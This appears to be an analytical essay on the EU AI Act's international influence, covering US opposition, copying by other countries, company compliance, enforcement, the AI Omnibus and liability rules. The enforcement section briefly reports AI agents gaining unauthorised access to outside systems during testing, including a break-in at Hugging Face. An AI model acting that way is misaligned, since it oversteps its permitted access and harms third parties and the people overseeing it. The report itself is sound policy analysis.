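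The Trump administration argues that governments don't need a new body of law for AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, launched the Carolina Principles on 1 September 2026 at a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. Kratsios said policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy ..." (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). On this view, laws against fraud, discrimination or dangerous products already apply to uses of AI, and extra rules delay useful products before anyone has shown that they do harm.

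Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified to Congress that policies like those of the AI Act would make the United States lose its lead in AI. The institute's *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers* reports his warning that American developers could be "squeezed" between the Brussels effect and a "Sacramento effect" (after California's capital), by which he meant excessive rules from states and cities.

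Thierer thus takes the Brussels effect more seriously than many of its European critics do. If companies could cheaply confine European requirements to Europe, those requirements would hardly burden them at home. His testimony is some evidence that American industry expects the Act to affect it, though a witness arguing against regulation has reason to stress the burden. The same article notes that not much of the world has copied the Act. Both can be true, since companies may adjust to a law that other legislatures have not adopted.

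His prediction about the American lead is harder to assess. GMF doubts that the AI Act explains Europe's lag, because many of its provisions were not yet in force. It points instead to fragmented capital markets, energy costs, the loss of skilled workers and a shortage of computing power. That addresses the claim that the Act has already held Europe back, but strict rules could still slow American companies in future, and Benifei himself had allowed for some loss of competitiveness.

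Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave a different answer at Chapel Hill. She argued that the two systems provide similar protections, Europe through "regulation in advance" and the United States through court cases and hundreds of state rules. This defence weakens the case for the AI Act as a model, because Congress has less reason to adopt the European approach if American courts and states produce comparable protection.

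The administration also resists arrangements that would not require anyone to copy the Act. On 29 September Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment that recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. The commentator Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. That autumn France proposed that the G7 countries coordinate their safety evaluations of advanced models and share information about risks and incidents through a working group. Echikson and Bologa report that the Trump administration blocked the agreement. The proposal was far more modest than a common law and closer to the technical cooperation that sceptics of the Brussels effect had recommended instead.

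### Autumn 2026

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission's Virkkunen acknowledged Washington's opposition but promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security. Trump had called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". The EU backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

On 22 October the European Parliament debated how to govern AI worldwide. Alex Agius Saliba, the Socialists and Democrats' vice-president for digital policy, said that with the AI Act and the GDPR the EU had "led the way on AI governance". He said it should now "turn that leadership into global action" by convening a global forum with the United States, China and other technological powers. He also rejected self-regulation by companies (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home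 and Abroad*).

Agius Saliba's proposal resembles the summit that Benifei and his colleagues had requested in April 2023, with China now included. It also shows how the group's case had changed. He claimed that Europe had gone first, but treated worldwide rules as something governments still had to negotiate. He would hardly have needed the forum if the AI Act were already the global norm or clearly becoming it.

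Other members wanted to go further. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, called for a binding "AI restraint treaty", modelled on arms control, that would include the United States and China. The Christian Democrat Axel Voss proposed international inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, mandatory testing before systems reach the market, and rules on liability. These proposals address dangers from the most advanced models and would create obligations between states, which a product safety law like the AI Act cannot do.

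Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who had helped lead the Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus, the law amending the AI Act, accused the Socialists and Greens of living on a "different planet". She said European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors while the left demanded more regulation. She argued that if Europe wanted to shape the global rules, "we must also lead in developing AI".

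Bradford's theory only partly supports Kokalari's argument. Under the theory, a regulator's power comes from its consumers, and the EU has imposed rules on industries that foreign companies dominate, including Google's. A country can set conditions for selling AI to its citizens without having an AI developer of its own. Kokalari's argument is stronger for a negotiated agreement of the kind Agius Saliba wanted, because Washington and Beijing have less reason to make concessions to a power that builds few of the models under discussion. Other governments may also hesitate to copy a law if they associate it with a weak industry.

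Part of the debate concerned the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. Agius Saliba criticised the Commission's withdrawal of the proposal. Benifei had also criticised it in a recent interview, arguing that fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating its victims, who may struggle to prove fault when a system acts autonomously. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner present, blamed the withdrawal on the reluctance of national governments. A country that copied only the AI Act would therefore still need its own rules on who compensates victims.

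On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Benifei had already been considering how to use such a result, according to Lenta.ru's *В Европарламенте рассказали о планах на случай победы демократов в США* (2026), a Russian news report based on a Politico article. It cites him as saying that talks were under way about upgrading the dialogue with Congress, which then amounted to a few meetings a year, and that one idea was a dedicated body for EU affairs within Congress.

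The day after the vote, he said in a statement that the result was a clear signal against Trump's agenda and that Europe was ready to "relaunch dialogue with the new Congress", as summarised in European Parliament (2026). The Brussels Times' longer account, *European Parliament calls for renewed US ties after election 'rebuke to Trump'* (2026), lists his priorities as a gradual return to zero tariffs, more support for Ukraine, an end to the crisis in the Middle East, and cooperation on raw materials and semiconductors. He also urged Congress to reclaim powers from the executive. Neither account mentions AI regulation, although the election had improved its prospects.

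Many of the winning Democrats had campaigned for AI safety rules, which Echikson and Bologa consider one of the most likely areas of transatlantic agreement. Democratic leaders were already working on such rules, and some Republicans supported them. Jordan will lose the chair of the Judiciary Committee. But American legislators can want safety rules for their own reasons, and a law with a similar purpose to the European one need not copy its risk tiers or product checks.

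European analysts were cautious. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that Wolfgang Ischinger, chairman of the Munich Security Conference, expected "more acrimony" from a president constrained by Congress at home. Trump keeps wide powers over trade and foreign policy, so he can continue to threaten tariffs over European digital rules and refuse international agreements on AI. He also keeps his veto, so until his term ends in January 2029, a federal AI law will need either his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

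## What other countries and AI companies did, 2024 to 2026

The US Congress passed no general AI law between 2024 and 2026, but legislatures elsewhere did, and every large AI company had to decide how to treat its European customers. Their choices are evidence on the two harder claims about the Act, that other countries would copy it and that it would become the world's norm.

### Who copied the law

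Similar wording alone is weak evidence that a country copied the AI Act. Peru's AI regulation, *Decreto Supremo Nº 115-2025-PCM* (Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, 2025), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The AI Act's definition is almost identical, because both follow one by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Better evidence would be drafters saying they drew on the Act, or matching details too specific to be a coincidence.

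| Jurisdiction | Law as of December 2026 | What matches the AI Act | Evidence of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | Duties for "high-impact" systems and very large models; no list of bans | Similar vocabulary |
| Japan | Promotion law of 2025, without fines | Very little | None; Japan chose a lighter approach |
| Brazil | Bill; only the Senate has passed it | Risk tiers, including a prohibited one | Similar structure |
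| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | Duties for "high-impact" systems | The government named the EU's draft as a reference point |
| Peru | Regulation in force since January 2026 | Risk tiers and bans | The decree's recitals cite only Peruvian law; a later bill cites the Act |
| Vietnam | In force since March 2026 | Risk tiers and labelling duties | Very similar details; the minister credited "several countries" |
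| United Kingdom | No general AI law | Very little | None |
| China | No general AI law, but binding rules on particular technologies | Labelling of AI-generated content | The main rules on generative AI predate the Act |
| Colorado | Passed in 2024; start later postponed to June 2026 | Duties for high-risk systems, for example in hiring | Similar vocabulary |
| California | In force since January 2026 | Duties on developers of the largest models | Drafters relied on a report by the state's own experts |
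| New York | Signed in December 2025, to apply from 2027 | Duties on developers of the largest models | The governor cited California's law |

Vietnam offers the best evidence for the de jure effect. Its law requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images and video in machine-readable form, and organisations using the system to tell people when such content could mislead them about real events (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The AI Act divides these duties in the same way, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Vietnam's law also applies to foreign companies and provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test systems under supervision.

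Lawyers disagree about how much the EU AI Act influenced Vietnam's AI law. The privacy professionals' association IAPP published an analysis calling the law "a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect". Aw, Pham and O'Leary, in *Vietnam's AI law now in force*, see only "conceptual influence", alongside domestic priorities such as more state oversight of new technology. Science minister Nguyen Manh Hung said the draft drew selectively on the laws and experience of several countries, according to VietnamPlus' *Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence hoped to create enough space for AI*, which doesn't report him naming the EU. The draft he presented in November 2025 had four risk levels, including "unacceptable", VietNamNet reported. The National Assembly adopted a version with three, removing the "unacceptable" level, which was the one most similar to the EU act.

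Peru kept a tier of prohibited uses. DLA Piper's *Regulation governing the use of artificial intelligence in Peru* lists prohibited, high-risk and acceptable uses, and places software for hiring and dismissal in the high-risk group, as the EU does. Osterling's *Nuevo marco legal para la IA en el Perú* (2025) shows that Peru's bans overlap with the EU's on manipulation and most real-time biometric identification in public places. Peru also bans systems with autonomous lethal capacity, which the AI Act does not cover because it excludes military uses.

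Peru's clearest acknowledgement of the AI Act came after the regulation, in November 2025, when the congresswoman Elizabeth Medina Hermosilla proposed amending the underlying AI law. The statement of reasons in her bill, *Ley que modifica la Ley N° 31814* (Medina Hermosilla, 2025), opens by describing the AI Act as the first comprehensive framework in the world. The bill shows that the Act has admirers in Lima, but it can't establish what the drafters of the earlier decree had in mind.

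Brazil has come close to passing a European-style AI law. In December 2024 the Senate approved a bill that would classify systems by their effect on human life and fundamental rights (Brasil de Fato, 2024). In June 2026 the president of the lower house, Hugo Motta, delayed the vote until he had an agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The next month Congress postponed the vote until after the autumn elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). Meanwhile, companies had to follow the electoral court's strict rules on AI in campaigns.

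South Korea's AI law uses similar language to the EU's but is enforced more lightly. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, explains that developers of high-impact systems file a risk review with the science ministry and may seek outside certification. Officials mostly enforce the law after a system goes on sale, and fines are capped at 30 million won (about €21,000), while the AI Act's largest fines reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Amazon's cloud division has since praised the Korean law as a reference for other countries because the government is spending the law's first year on guidance rather than penalties, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. Amazon has an interest in mild enforcement, but its praise shows that the EU now competes with lighter regulatory models for other legislatures' attention.

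China wrote its own AI rules, and those on generative AI took effect in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. So although the Act was the first comprehensive AI law, it was not the first binding set of AI rules.

### Why so few followed

Bologa's review of foreign legislation found only Canada and Brazil drafting frameworks similar to the Act, with Peru as an outlier whose laws echoed it. Canada's bill had already lapsed by then, because Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Since the review, Vietnam has passed a law and Peru has put its regulation into force. On balance, this is slightly better for the EU, but neither Vietnam nor Peru has a large AI industry or a market that foreign developers would redesign their products to enter.

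She offers three explanations. The Act combines product safety checks, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute, which makes it hard to copy. The EU also legislated before the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe had settled on common ground. And companies have to pay for much of their compliance before they can sell a product, whereas Britain and Japan let them release it and monitor it. The first explanation contrasts with Bradford's earlier view that the detail in EU statutes is an advantage because it saves smaller countries the trouble of drafting. That detail helps a government that wants to adopt a whole system, but it's less useful to one that wants three or four ideas.

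Norway is incorporating the AI Act into its national law, but it is obliged to adopt most EU market rules as a member of the European Economic Area. Switzerland, which is not a member and has no such obligation, rejected the Act's approach in favour of targeted changes to existing laws.

Crum expected this sort of selective borrowing. He prefers the theory of experimentalist governance, in which governments share broad goals but no one sets the rules for all of them. Each tries different instruments, watches the others' results and copies whatever seems to suit its own circumstances. He thought the bans were the part of the Act other countries were most likely to adopt, because they are specific, while much of the rest prescribes procedures and leaves companies and standards bodies to supply the content.

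Peru's example supports Crum's guess about the bans, while Vietnam's missing tier counts against it. His wider argument has done better, as the rules on large models show. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had set a reporting threshold of 10^26, and California and South Korea use that higher figure, so these rules did not simply spread from the EU. Crum's theory is difficult to disprove, however, because both copying and divergence can count as learning. Bradford's theory makes a prediction that is easier to disprove, and for statutes it has mostly failed so far.

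Virkkunen argued at Chapel Hill that American courts and states already provide similar protections. If she was right, copying EU rules matters less than it seems. Alongside her argument, Stan mentions an August settlement in which Meta agreed with 51 attorneys general to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours a day.

That is a substantial restriction, but it concerns social media, binds one company, and came after the alleged harm. California's law on large models is a better example for Virkkunen, since it makes developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, much as the EU does. But it does little for someone whose loan application was rejected by a bank's software. If the two systems are converging, they are converging on rules for the most powerful models, and much less on rules for the everyday decisions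 that make up much of the AI Act's high-risk list.

### Treaties and declarations

European rules can also spread through international agreements. In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf treats this as a separate kind of Brussels effect, in which a country adopts European standards indirectly by implementing a treaty that the EU shaped.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States under Biden signed it. The convention sets out general principles and leaves each country considerable freedom over how to apply them to private companies. Switzerland plans to implement the convention instead of adopting the AI Act.

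The statement adopted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 is weaker still because it is not binding. Crum notes that it echoes many of the Act's concerns without naming the Act as an inspiration. All EU member states and China supported it, while the United States and Britain refused to sign. The EU backs the 2026 proposal by Finland and Norway for a body to monitor AI safety, but a government could join such a body without adopting any part of the AI Act. These texts show that many countries share the EU's concerns, but that falls far short of adopting its solution.

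### One model for every market

The de facto effect is most likely with general-purpose models, because training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive. The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025. A month earlier, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the law.

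OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the initial signatories. A company that refuses the code must still comply with the law and demonstrate its compliance some other way.

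The safety chapter applies to developers of the most capable models. They have to write down how they will identify and test for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and report serious incidents. A developer does most of this work on the model itself, before release. If it finds a dangerous capability and trains the model to refuse certain requests, customers in Texas and Milan usually get the same safer model. Greenleaf names Anthropic as an example of a company adopting European standards voluntarily.

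It's harder to show that the EU caused this. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, all before the code existed. The code drew on such frameworks, and California now requires large developers to publish theirs. The EU turned companies' promises into commitments a regulator can check. Under the Act, a developer that follows a competitor in dropping a costly test may put its European sales at risk. American users benefit too, as long as the developer sells the same model in both markets.

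Companies can vary features by region more easily than models. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces, so a maker of video-call software has to disable such a feature for employers in Milan, but it can use a location setting to keep selling it in Texas. Meta went further in 2024, when the licence for its Llama models that could read images excluded companies based in the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, though its main objection was to data protection rules rather than the AI Act. European regulation thus narrowed the product for Europeans without changing it elsewhere.

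Crum doubts that most AI applications will behave like the internet platforms that spread the GDPR. Customers can often replace one AI model with another, and companies that build AI into cars or medical devices already adapt their products to each market. If he is right, the AI Act's global effect will be strongest among a few developers of large models and much weaker among the thousands of companies that build on them.

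Researchers at the Thomson Reuters Foundation examined corporate documents from almost 3,000 companies worldwide and found that nearly half of those citing the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, presents this as growing evidence of a global effect. But any American company selling AI in Europe has reason to mention the Act in its disclosures, regardless of its practices at home. The finding confirms that foreign companies take the law seriously, but it doesn't show whether they apply it to customers elsewhere. The article also acknowledges that some American firms have responded to EU digital rules by making Europe-only versions of their products.

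Korean businesses have made a similar distinction. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026) reports that people in the industry expected European enforcement to change little in South Korea, where a domestic law already applied, but thought companies expanding abroad had to prepare for it.

### Enforcement begins

The Commission could not punish developers of general-purpose models for breaking the Act until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand information and, as a final step, impose fines. On 1 September it sent its first requests for information to more than 30 providers. Stan reports that the requests dealt mostly with safety and copyright. Interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute cited press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the recipients, even though Meta had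 refused to sign the code.

The Commission also began looking into incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to outside organisations' systems during testing. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Act was designed around products that people buy, but a model can do damage before its developer has sold it to anyone. The Commission's scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models that companies use internally. Virkkunen said in Dublin in October that the existing Act was sufficient. The Christian Democrat Axel Voss disagreed about its enforcement and complained that companies were not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models.

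A questionnaire is an early step, and companies can answer it without changing anything. But it gives the EU a legal right, which most countries in the table lack, to ask American developers how they test models used worldwide. The answers could affect customers everywhere if the AI Office demands a change to the model itself, but only customers in Europe if it demands just a European warning label or setting.

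### The AI Omnibus

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on time, but those for high-risk systems did not. Under the original Act, the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The AI Omnibus, which the member states approved in June 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

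The law does more than postpone. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out the other main changes:

- National authorities have until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes.
- The Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. The Commission can add safety requirements under the EU's machinery law instead.
- Where laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices already contain similar requirements for AI, the Commission can limit the Act's application.
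- From December 2026 the EU bans systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.
- Providers get a shorter grace period for marking AI-generated content, ending on 2 December 2026.

The Omnibus loosened some rules and tightened others. Its new ban is the kind of specific rule that Crum expected other countries to borrow.

The delay makes it harder for the Act to serve as a model. Legislators in Brazil, for example, will have no European results before 2028 to show whether the high-risk rules prevent discrimination or what they cost small companies. Vietnam gave existing systems in health care, education and finance 18 months from March 2026 to comply, and other existing systems 12, so its law should apply to all of them by September 2027, three months before the EU's requirements for high-risk uses begin. Companies outside Europe also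 have less reason to redesign their products for rules that the EU has already postponed once and might postpone again.

The argument for delay is that European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that tell companies how to meet the Act's abstract requirements. Without them, makers of CV-screening software and national inspectors would both have had to guess what counts as adequate data quality or human oversight. A chaotic start might have discouraged imitators more than a late one. Colorado's experience gives this view some support, since legislators there also postponed a law on high-risk systems before companies had to comply with it.

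The case for delay is convincing where the extra time produces usable standards. But the need for more time doesn't explain the exemption for machinery, which is a lasting change in the Act's scope. The Omnibus probably makes the high-risk rules more workable in Europe but less attractive abroad, at least until there is evidence that they work. It matters less for the de facto effect, which depends mainly on the general-purpose AI rules that the EU left in force.

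### What victims can claim

Benifei objected to the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive because the AI Act gives people harmed by an AI system no general right to compensation. The Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and dropped it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. In his October 2026 interview for Jahangir's programme, Benifei argued for a new attempt and discussed how hard it is to assign responsibility when one company trains a model, another builds a product on it and a third uses that product.

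The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains that EU consumers can claim compensation for damage caused by defective products. The rules, updated in 2024, cover software and apply in their new form to products sold from 9 December 2026. They deal with injury, damaged property and lost data, so they help someone injured by a faulty surgical robot. A job applicant rejected by a biased program has suffered none of these and would have to rely on discrimination law, and it can be hard to find out how the program reached its decision.

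Members of the European Parliament disagreed about AI liability. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover the testing and development of AI as well as finished products (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). She compared AI companies with the maker of a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook, parts of which had yet to take effect. But those parts are duties to prevent harm, and even when they apply, they will not give courts a rule for deciding who should pay once harm has happened.

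South Korea has run into the same problem. 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that the lawyer Kang Ji-won argued in November 2026 that the country's new law left it unclear which companies had which duties. Kang also argued that the law lacked adequate procedures for establishing responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident. Neither law would show a country looking for a complete model how to handle such cases.
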